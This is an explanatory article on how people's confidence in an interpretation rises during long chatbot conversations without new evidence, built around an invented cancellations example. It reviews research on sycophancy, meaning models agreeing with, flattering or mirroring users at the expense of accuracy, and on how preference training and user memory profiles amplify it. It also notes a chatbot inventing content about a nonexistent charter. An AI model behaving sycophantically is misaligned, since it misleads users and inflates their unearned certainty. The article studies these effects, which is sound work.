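# Epistemic drift in long conversations with AI: how confidence in an interpretation grows without evidence

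## What epistemic drift is

Epistemic drift is a gradual rise in a person's confidence in an interpretation during a long conversation with an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, without evidence that would justify the rise. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and the reasons for it.) An interpretation is a claim about what data, an event or a text means that goes beyond what the material itself states. For example, a chart can show that sales fell in March, but the claim that new packaging caused the fall is an interpretation. Much of the writing about these conversations concerns people who came to believe outlandish things, sometimes with terrible results, but drift requires neither an illness nor an outlandish belief. It can happen in a conversation about a spreadsheet, as in the following invented example.

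The manager of a subscription service notices that cancellations have risen from 40 a week to 52. The company has just redesigned its account page, and the manager is about 55% confident that the redesign is the cause. The manager describes the page to a chatbot and asks whether it could be responsible. The chatbot replies that customers who would once have paused their subscriptions now leave, because the new page moved the "pause" button from beside "cancel" into a menu. A few turns later they are calling this "lost-pause churn" ("churn" means customers leaving) and treating it as established. They calculate that twelve extra cancellations a week make 624 a year, plan how to bring back the old page, and draft a tactful note to the design team. By the tenth turn the manager is 90% sure that the redesign is the cause.

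The week-by-week figures, which nobody has opened, show that the rise began two weeks before the redesign went live. The redesign therefore did not start the rise, though it may have made things worse later.

This is drift because the manager grew more confident, no new evidence distinguished the redesign from other possible causes (a price change, a competitor's offer, the season or chance), and nobody made a grounding check. A grounding check compares an interpretation with its data, or with a source outside the conversation, in a way that could lower confidence in the interpretation. Drift requires all three conditions, and the one about evidence needs the most care.

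Going from 55% to 90% is a bigger step than it looks, because the odds rise from about 1.2 to 1 to 9 to 1. To justify that, the manager would need evidence roughly seven times as probable if the redesign caused the rise as it would be if something else did (a likelihood ratio of about seven). The mechanism may have been slight evidence if the manager had doubted that a web page could drive customers away at all. But the chatbot could have produced an equally plausible mechanism for a price change or a competitor's discount if the manager had asked about those, so the mechanism is no reason to favour the redesign over them. The name adds no evidence, and neither does the 624, which is 12 multiplied by 52 weeks and would be the same whatever the cause.

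Talking a problem through can still produce new evidence without new data. Suppose a reply had prompted the manager to remember that half the cancellations come in by phone, from customers who never see the account page. That would be evidence about the rival explanations, and it would be reasonable for the manager to change their confidence in response.

A grounding check must be able to contradict the interpretation. Opening the spreadsheet could do that. Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" may or may not shake the manager's confidence, but unless it leads a person or the chatbot to check the figures, the theory is compared only with more conversation.

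If the unopened spreadsheet showed the rise starting the day after the new page went live, the manager would probably be right about the redesign. But the same ten turns, word for word, would still be drift, because they would have led to 90% confidence whatever the spreadsheet showed.

Epistemic drift can be measured using calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a person is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence turn out to be true. A single claim can't show whether someone is calibrated, so imagine 100 managers in this position whose 55% confidence is well calibrated at the start, meaning the redesign is to blame in 55 of the 100 companies. All of them have the ten-turn conversation, none opens the figures, and all end up 90% confident. The redesign is still to blame in only 55 companies, so their confidence has risen by 35 percentage points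 without any gain in accuracy. All 100 managers have drifted, including the 55 whose belief is true. Their Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts that averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), worsens from about 0.25 to 0.37. A manager who answered "fifty-fifty" would have scored 0.25.

### Two senses of grounding

The manager probably felt afterwards that the conversation had covered the theory thoroughly. It had, but only in the sense of conversational grounding, which is the work two speakers do to establish that they have understood each other. They say "right", ask "you mean the account page?" or accept each other's paraphrases. Evidential grounding is the link between a claim and the data or sources that support it.

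The cancellations conversation could go very well by the conversational standard. Suppose an early reply mentioned the checkout page, the manager corrected it to the account page, and every later reply got it right. The manager answered one summary with "yes, exactly", and by the sixth turn both sides could use "lost-pause churn" without explaining it. These repairs and confirmations were successful, but none of them was evidence about the week in which cancellations began to rise. "Yes, exactly" confirmed that the summary matched what the manager meant, though it is easy to mistake that for confirmation that the summary was true.

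Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, call part of this confusion "false confirmation". They argue that people mistake fluent text for grounded text, and that when a model's output agrees with a user's hunch, the user takes the agreement as confirmation even where both are wrong. The paper proposes a conceptual framework and does not measure how often this happens. *Characterizing the spiral*, which deals with delusions associated with AI, goes further and suggests that the feeling of being understood and validated may itself take hold of a person's judgement, whatever the content. If that is right, good conversational grounding can hide a lack of evidential grounding. However, the suggestion comes from severe cases, and it is unclear how far it applies to a manager with a hunch about a web page.

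### What a reply is made from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text. Before each reply, the model processes its context: the conversation so far, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, any stored memory of the user, and any documents or search results that the user or the software has added. It then computes how probable each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats until the reply is complete. Further training, partly on people's ratings of answers, has shaped these probabilities. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) therefore treats outputs as "interpretive proposals", statistical continuations that guide action only once a person takes them up.

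The manager's suspicion was in the model's context from the first message, but the weekly figures were never included. A model can produce many sensible sentences about why a redesign might lose customers without having the dates when this company lost them, and the reader may see no sign that the dates are missing. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the more general point that a recalled fact, an inference and a guess can all appear in the same confident prose.

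This limit was particular to that conversation, since many chatbots can now open files, run calculations and search the web. The manager could have made a grounding check by attaching the spreadsheet and asking when the rise began. The model would then have had the dates in its context, and a single reply might have answered the question.

### Hallucination, persuasion, misinformation, delusion

Drift is easy to confuse with several better-known problems, and in practice they often turn up together.

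Epistemic drift differs from hallucination, the usual word for a model producing false information that nobody intended. *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* uses that word somewhat reluctantly, because a language model is not conscious and cannot hallucinate as a person does. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) includes a stock example among others, the lawyer who cited non-existent legal cases in court. The error there is in particular sentences, and looking up the cases exposes it. Drift can happen without any invented facts, as with the pause button, which really did move. The philosopher Lucy Osler has proposed a wider notion of hallucination. According to Nautilus, which interviewed Osler, people "hallucinate with" chatbots, so the error belongs to the exchange and not to the machine alone.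 This is closer to drift, but it still implies that the result is false, and the result of drift may be true.

In persuasion, unlike drift, someone has chosen the conclusion in advance. For example, a company might instruct its chatbot to talk departing customers into staying, and a customer who logs on to cancel might renew for another year instead. In the cancellations case, nobody set out to show that the redesign was to blame. The manager brought that theory to the conversation, and a manager who had started out suspecting the price change might well have ended up nearly certain of that instead. Persuasion can also rely on good evidence, in which case the listener's new confidence may be justified. The tendency of models to agree with, flatter or mirror the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy and has its own research literature.

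Misinformation is false or misleading content. Suppose a trade newsletter wrongly reports that a competitor lost a fifth of its customers after a similar redesign, and the manager's confidence rises to 75% after reading it. That is a reasonable response to bad evidence, and the remedy is to correct the evidence. A person who has drifted has no bad evidence to correct, which is partly why drift is hard to notice in oneself.

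Delusion is a contested psychiatric term. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) quote the DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual, which defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". They add that such definitions struggle to separate delusions from superstition, religious experience or conspiratorial thinking. The word "fixed" still helps distinguish delusion from drift, because drift describes how confidence grew, whereas delusion describes, among other things, how that confidence withstands contrary evidence. The manager would probably abandon the theory on seeing the spreadsheet. By contrast, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues cite the case of a person who spent several weeks in a delusional conversation with a chatbot about a supposedly groundbreaking mathematical theory.

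The two can still be connected. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a range of presentations from "subclinical epistemic drift" to clinical delusion, and a long conversation that ends in a delusional spiral may well have included an earlier stretch like the manager's ten turns. But arranging cases by severity does not show that mild ones tend to become severe. Most people who talk themselves into a wrong theory about cancellations presumably do not go on to develop delusions.

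### How writers have used the term

Aant Elzinga, a theorist of science at the University of Gothenburg, introduced the term "epistemic drift" in 1985 to describe a change in how institutions judge research. Elzinga argued that under strong political and commercial pressure, the emphasis moves from science's internal quality control to outside assessments of relevance. A community's standard for good work changes over years, without any individual necessarily becoming surer of anything. Epistemic drift in conversations with AI is similar in that something other than the quality of the evidence ends up determining what people accept.

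The term entered discussions of chatbots through psychiatry. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist, and colleagues published a study of AI-associated delusions in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, which Rachel Sim reported as a warning about chatbots that encourage delusions in vulnerable people. Nielsen and Osler quote the group's definition of epistemic drift as a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures". This definition describes a loss of trust in what other people know. The manager has lost none of that trust and would believe the finance department at once if it called.

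Clinical usage also varies somewhat. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* uses the term for the way a patient's delusional beliefs may become more entrenched over long interactions, which is an increase in confidence. The two kinds of drift can reinforce each other, since the surer someone is of a private theory, the less the experts who reject it will seem to count. But they are separate quantities, so measuring one does not measure the other.

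Nielsen and Osler think that describing the problem in terms of beliefs misses something deeper. Their term "existential drift" refers to a gradual change in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary, which need not involve psychosis or any delusional belief. They developed the concept through philosophical analysis and say that, at the time, the field had anecdotes, case reports and commentaries but no systematic empirical research. The concept may fit some of the severe cases better than any account based on probabilities. It does not fit the manager, who is overconfident in one opinion about a web page but whose sense of what is real and ordinary is much the same as before.

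Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, who are psychologists, come closest to describing the ordinary case. Their "cognitive drift" covers gradual, systematic changes in "beliefs, confidence thresholds, interpretive frames, and perceptions of reality". They distinguish it from "behavioral drift", which covers changes in what people then do, such as checking less. They say that confidence can increase over repeated interactions even without new information, but they offer this as a conjecture within a research framework that is mostly about how to intervene. Their concept is also much broader than the one in the cancellations example. A user who slowly loses interest in uncomfortable evidence has drifted in their sense, even if no particular belief has become stronger.

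Other writers apply the term to machines and to data. Rosenbacke and colleagues use it for both users and models, for instance when an AI agent working through a long task builds step after step on a weak early assumption. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) is about scientific inference in general. It warns that observations can become less reliable without the data revealing it, so that confidence misleads and collecting more data makes the error worse. It advises researchers to stop drawing conclusions until someone has validated the observations externally. In the manager's case, the observations are sound, but nobody has looked at them.

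Razeghi's "interpretive misplacement" is closely related to epistemic drift. It happens when people treat a fluent interpretation as the settled meaning of something, with no stated sources or scope, no competing interpretations, and no way to trace the support. Razeghi distinguishes it from factual error, as the definition of drift does. But misplacement can be complete after one reply, whereas drift is a change over time, so detecting it requires measuring a person's confidence at least twice.

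From here on, epistemic drift means that confidence in an interpretation rises over a conversation, as in the cancellations example, without new evidence to distinguish that interpretation from its rivals and without anyone making a grounding check. Drift in this sense can occur whether or not the interpretation is true, the person is ill, or anyone intended it.

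## How a chatbot's replies come to follow the user's interpretation

When the manager asked whether the redesign might have caused the cancellations, the chatbot explained how it might have. It could instead have listed four possible causes and asked for the weekly figures. The way developers train chatbots makes the explanation more likely than the list. The text the model processes before each reply has the same effect, and after a few turns that text includes much of the model's own writing.

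### Training for approval

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. Pre-training on a vast body of text comes first. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample conversations that show how an assistant should answer. Preference training then starts with people comparing two replies to the same message and choosing the better one. Training needs far more ratings than people could supply, so developers commonly use the choices to train a second model, the preference model, which gives any reply a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. The name for this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (Some recipes skip the preference model and train the chatbot on the choices directly.)

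In the most widely used version, the gap between two replies' scores gives the probability that a rater would choose one over the other. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 0.5 means about a 62% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring reply. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, agreement raises a reply's score whether or not the evidence supports the user.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people prefer replies that agree with the user, using rating data from the training of Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of a reply being chosen. The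 effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

The same researchers then tested Claude 2's preference model on 266 common misconceptions. A reply that agreed persuasively with the misconception outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, the agreeing reply usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The 45% is more informative because the 95% partly reflects the difference between persuasive and terse writing. The bare corrections gave no reasons, and the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

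In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the conditions under which a slight bias in the ratings grows into a strong tendency in the chatbot. In their idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores.

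Suppose that before this stage, half of the likely replies to the manager endorsed the redesign theory and half questioned it, and that endorsing replies score 0.5 higher. If β is 2, the odds of an endorsement are multiplied by e (about 2.7), which raises the share of endorsing replies from 50% to 73%. If β is 4, the share rises to 88%, although the raters whose choices produced the scores would have chosen the endorsing reply only 62% of the time.

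The same training reduces sycophancy if the highest-scoring replies are mostly ones that correct the user. It has little effect where the model already gives one answer almost every time. If only 1% of replies would have endorsed a claim (that 12 times 52 is 700, for instance), the training that raised the share of endorsing replies to the manager from 50% to 73% would raise this share to less than 3%. Replies about the cause of the cancellations can shift much more because, as is often the case with interpretations, nothing in the model's context settles the question and the model could readily give either kind of reply.

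How much this stage contributes to agreement in real chatbots is less clear than the usual account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons to see whether people chose the more agreeable reply. Most often the two replies were equally agreeable. Where they differed, people favored the more agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set from annotators in five countries.

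Much of that advantage came from cases where the user was right, so a good reply should have agreed. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. The reward for agreement therefore depends heavily on which people developers ask and what they ask them to judge.

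In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using the copies that developers had released from each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

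This weakens the claim that raters are the main cause, but it does not rule them out. Much of the text used to fine-tune these models came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so some of the raters' influence may have been indirect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that small models may be a poor guide to large ones. Still, the finding is consistent with that of Sharma and colleagues, who in 2023 reported sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning had begun.

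Automated judges may also train chatbots to agree with users. Developers increasingly have one model grade another's replies against a written list of criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write such criteria for pleasant-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on 20 such values. Rewarding each value produced more inappropriate agreement than rewarding its opposite, by about 3 points on average. They had picked these 20 because they expected them to cause this problem, and a random selection of values had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that training can encourage agreement by accident, but not how often this happens.

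### How context and memory increase agreement

Training gives a model a general tendency to agree with users, and the context contains the particular interpretation it comes to agree with. Most tests of sycophancy use a single message from an invented user, so they leave out the history that real users build up.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their ordinary questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, all in one continuous conversation. They sent about 90 queries each on average, on subjects from statistics homework to personal finance. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and compared the replies with replies generated without any history.

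They distinguished two forms of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery that protects the user's good opinion of themselves. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, which can happen without explicit endorsement. A chatbot that assures the manager that an unfair note to the design team is perfectly fair shows agreement sycophancy. One that treats every new fact about the cancellations as a fact about the redesign shows perspective sycophancy, even if it never says the redesign is to blame.

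To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In all ten, the forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the writer was at fault. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

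Each model answered with no context, after unrelated conversations of similar length, after a participant's real conversations, and with a memory profile that summarized the participant's personality based on those real conversations. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without context, then the change in percentage points that Jain and colleagues estimated for each kind of context.

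| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | User's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1* | +2* | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6* |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5* | +3* |

\* Not statistically significant.

In three of the five models, a short memory profile of the user raised agreement far more than the conversations it summarized. The profiles came with an instruction to tailor the reply to the user's personality, which may explain part of the increase, but the experiment can't separate the instruction's effect from the profile's. The researchers had no access to commercial memory features, which may work differently.

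GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of user context, though a supplementary analysis that pooled all the kinds of context found a rise of about 6 points with memory profiles. Llama 4 Scout's results are hard to interpret because more than a third of the real histories made it produce gibberish, and the researchers excluded those.

The results were different for perspective sycophancy, the tendency to mirror a user's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each wrote short explanations of possible government policies on ten political topics, with and without a participant's history. The participants rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. History alone made no significant difference. Ratings rose only when the model could work out the participant's politics from the conversation, by a quarter to half a point.

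The manager's chatbot would not have had to infer the manager's theory, since the manager stated it in the first message. It is an open question whether a suspicion about a web page affects a model's replies in the same way as a political outlook.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended the test to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, all since superseded. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement and tested them with various kinds of context. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

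Length alone does not seem to be the cause. A long run of unrelated mathematics, science and coding questions lowered inappropriate agreement by about 1.5 points, whereas a long personal conversation raised it by around 2, even when the conversation was someone else's. Jain and colleagues, however, found rises after unrelated conversations, although they used different models and different filler, mostly general information and writing tasks. The profile's effect also weakened when a long conversation separated it from the message.

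In the same test, with no added context, the models agreed inappropriately 14% of the time when a message signalled that the user was open to disagreement, and 34% of the time when it signalled that the user was not. The manager began with a question ("could the redesign be responsible?") and within a few turns was asking for the annual cost of lost-pause churn, which leaves much less room for doubt. The experiment used single messages, so it did not test whether the result also holds when a user grows firmer during a conversation. If it does, the chatbot becomes less likely to correct the user as the need for correction grows.

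### When earlier replies become premises

Each reply becomes part of the context for the next one. By the fifth turn, the context might contain one sentence of suspicion from the manager and several hundred words from the chatbot about pause buttons. The software labels who wrote each message, but not which sentences rest on data. When the manager asks for a plan to restore the old page, the model computes its answer from a text in which the redesign is already assumed to be the cause, and a plan is a sensible continuation of that text.

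Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that every output contains inferences, that these stay in the context as material for further inferences, and that the current message gradually loses influence over the reply. Yao gives the example of an imagined user who repeatedly says they are too tired to write a report, while the chatbot treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it. The account follows naturally from how these models work, but it is a conceptual framework without data and does not establish how strong the effect is.

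Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured something close to this. They asked models to take a position on moral dilemmas, requests with safety implications and political questions, had them carry out a long task, and then asked again. They use "stated belief" to mean the position a model gives when asked. They also measured behaviour by setting tasks in which the choice of a software tool implied a position.

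After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 24.9% and its behaviour in 40.0%. Reading without debate had smaller effects. After reading long texts by political and historical figures, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%.

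The changes seem to have come more from the general slant of the material than from particular facts. In a small follow-up with Grok 4, the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to the question in each conservative text, and the model changed position just as often. With progressive texts, the results varied without a clear pattern.

When one model tried to persuade another, the second model's stated position changed mostly in the early rounds, while its behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. This suggests that asking the chatbot whether other causes are still possible would not reliably show the manager whether the conversation had drifted. The chatbot might well say yes and still draft the note to the design team as if the other causes had been ruled out.

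Geng and colleagues did not isolate the influence of a model's own words. In a debate, half of the new text comes from an opponent, and in the reading task all of it comes from outside the model. Their results show that accumulated text can change what a model states and does, as Yao's account requires, but not how much of the change in an ordinary conversation comes from the model's own replies. Other researchers have tried to estimate that share from real chat logs.

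### Whether the model's own confidence rises

A chatbot might grow more confident in a theory with each reply and pass that confidence on to the user. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested the first part of this explanation, with a preregistered prediction that models would become more confident as they built on their own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each answered 15 questions and then responded to four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. The study compared each model's stated confidence in its first and fifth replies.

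None of the three models showed a significant rise in confidence. GPT-5.2 rose by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.001, both well within what chance could produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 0.032 (p = .029; chance alone would produce a change this large about 3% of the time). Nearly all of that fall came from open-ended questions, where its confidence dropped from about 87% to 78%. On factual questions, all three models began close to certainty and stayed there.

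The study tested each model on only fifteen questions, five of them open-ended, so it could easily have missed a small rise, particularly in GPT-5.2, which gained 0.026 on the open-ended questions. Harshavardhan also reports that GPT-5.2 became worse calibrated under repeated follow-ups, but its average error was 0.06 at the fourth turn and 0.63 at the fifth, which looks more like noise than a trend. One follow-up asked what the model was most and least confident about, which may have led the models to hedge somewhat. The study is still useful evidence against a large, general rise.

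The follow-ups were also neutral, whereas the manager kept approving. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, included approval. In that study small open models answered short factual questions, and a scripted user then asked again, told the model that it was correct, or told it that it was wrong, sometimes supplying an answer and sometimes not. Tran tracked four measures that researchers commonly use for a model's confidence:

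- the confidence that the model states when asked for a number
- the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, known as sequence likelihood
- the output of a simple classifier, which Tran trained on the model's internal activity during first answers to predict whether they were correct, and then left unchanged
- the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true or false

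The four measures disagreed about the same replies. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Tran studied most closely, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed the same. Sequence likelihood often rose over the same turns, probably because a model finds its own earlier wording easy to reproduce. The classifier's output rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so it was measuring something other than truth. On new questions, this result held for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support from one other model, but did not hold for the remaining four. The true-or-false measure barely changed unless the user pushed a wrong answer.

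"The model became more confident" can therefore be true on one measure and false on another, even within the same conversation. Sequence likelihood measures how predictable the wording has become. A chatbot that has written "lost-pause churn" four times is very likely to write it a fifth time, whatever probability it would give the theory if the manager asked.

Tran also found that supplying an answer often made a model change its own, whether the supplied answer was right or wrong. Approval and repeated questions almost never corrected a mistake. Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once, asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing.

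The manager's problem is very different from a short factual question, but the comparison is uncomfortable because the manager's first message already contained a possible answer, the redesign. Most of what followed was approval, and nobody suggested a different answer.

A user's confidence can thus rise while the model's stated confidence stays level or falls, so a chatbot whose own estimates never rise does not protect the user against drift. Suppose the manager's chatbot, if asked, would have given the redesign theory a 60% chance of being right on the second turn and 55% on the tenth. The manager could still have gone from 55% to 90% over those turns, because they never asked for the estimate and saw only replies that explained the theory, named it and put a cost on it. Both experiments used scripted messages with no human participants, so they cannot show how often users' confidence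 and the model's diverge.

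## Why fluent agreement makes people more confident

If the chatbot's own confidence need not rise, the manager's extra confidence has to come from how the manager reads the replies. People can't inspect their own understanding directly, so they judge it partly by how easily an explanation reads, whether it seems complete, and whether anyone else agrees. These cues are often reliable. Muddled explanations tend to be hard to follow. If a colleague in finance had separately studied the figures and also blamed the redesign, the manager would have had good reason to be more confident. But a chatbot can supply all three cues for a theory nobody has checked.

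Fluency is the ease with which a person reads and understands a text. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were more likely to judge a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the colour of the print stood out clearly from the background, although the colour has no bearing on whether the statement is true. The effect was small, but legibility is only one source of fluency. A chatbot's prose is also grammatical and orderly, and after a few turns it uses the reader's own vocabulary.

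A story can also feel complete when it isn't. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants rated themselves lower after writing out, step by step, how the devices worked, because writing the explanation had exposed gaps in their understanding. The manager never had to write such an explanation, because the chatbot wrote out the steps from a moved pause button to a lost customer. Following someone else's explanation probably exposes fewer gaps than producing one.

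### More material and more talk

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people's confidence can grow faster than their accuracy as they learn more about a case. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp published an experiment in which 32 people (eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates) read about a 29-year-old man called Joseph Kidd. The file had four parts: a short introduction, Kidd's childhood, his school and college years, and his time in the army and afterwards. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions and said how confident they were. Oskamp based the questions on facts from the case, but answering them required a judgement about what Kidd was like.

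Participants' average confidence rose from 33% after the first part to 53% after the last, while their accuracy went from 26% to 28%. Guessing among the five options would have scored 20%. The gap grew from about 7 points to 25, although everything they read was real information about Kidd. They also changed fewer answers as they went on, which suggests they were fitting new details into a picture they had already formed.

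Oskamp used only one patient and had no comparison group that answered four times without new material, so repetition may explain some of the rise in confidence. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined later studies and found a small positive correlation between confidence and accuracy. More confident clinicians are right slightly more often, but all of them could still become overconfident as they read more about a patient.

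Talking has a similar effect. In 1995 Chip Heath and Richard Gonzalez reported three studies in which people discussed a decision with others and then made it alone. In the studies that used sports predictions, discussion made people more confident but did not make their predictions more accurate or their confidence better calibrated. Heath and Gonzalez proposed that people who have to explain a choice construct a rationale for it, which makes them surer. If the extra confidence had come from information people collected from each other, their predictions should have improved too.

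This seems to contradict the experiment with zips and toilets, where explaining made people less sure. The difference may be in what they were explaining. Someone describing how a zip works soon reaches a step they can't explain, but someone giving reasons for a choice they have already made can nearly always find another. The manager was justifying a choice, and the chatbot made this easier by finding most of the reasons.

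### Long answers and a confident manner

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation's length from the quality of the answer. Participants read a model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short-answer questions, then estimated how likely each answer was to be right. When they read the models' default explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them even more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

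In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study, Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think the models know the "calibration gap". The researchers narrowed it by rewording explanations to reflect how confident the model was, so people respond to signs of doubt when a reply contains them. The experiments used separate questions with known answers. They show how people can trust a single reply too much, but participants had no theory of their own for the model to agree with.

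*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how readers misjudge answers. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The first round had ten questions about real events, and the second had seven everyday problems, such as a bus passenger's rights after a delay. The third had six questions designed to mislead, some about things that don't exist. The evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on separate criteria in the first two rounds, and reported errors on a yes-or-no form in the third.

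The evaluators confused correctness with depth or with how recent the information was, and relevance with consistency. They also confused groundedness, which is close to evidential grounding, with depth. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators reduced a detailed form to a few general impressions, which were strongly influenced by the length of the answer and the number of references. One evaluator complained that the data was "not fully justified as the response is too brief", although the answer was clear and complete.

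In the third round, the researchers asked about changes made by a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, using other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators reported the problem. They may have taken the list as helpful extra detail, since the reply was right about the charter and UNESCO has published on the subject.

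Oliveira and colleagues say that the evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, but their design can't establish this. The questions, the rating form and the number of answers all changed between rounds, so any of these could explain a change in the evaluators' behaviour. All three evaluators also belonged to the research team, and they judged isolated answers instead of holding conversations. The list of chatbots is unclear too, since the text names DeepSeek and Le Chat where a table has Claude and Copilot. The study is best read as a set of close observations. The observations are still somewhat worrying, because the evaluators were academics tasked with looking for faults, and a manager who wants to fix a web page has less reason to look for them.

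### What agreement adds

These effects can occur even when the reply doesn't agree with the reader. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, that tested what agreement adds. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, another with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a version told to question those views. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated their position on gun control and how certain they were of it.

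The second experiment, with 1,019 people, repeated this with GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, talking to the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbot did the opposite. People also saw the chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and the one that challenged them as highly biased.

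In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, and others validated or disagreed with the user without giving any facts. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. If the same holds for the manager, the account of the pause button was the persuasive part, and "great question" did little harm. A user who has learned to ignore compliments may therefore still become more extreme and more certain after reading one-sided facts.

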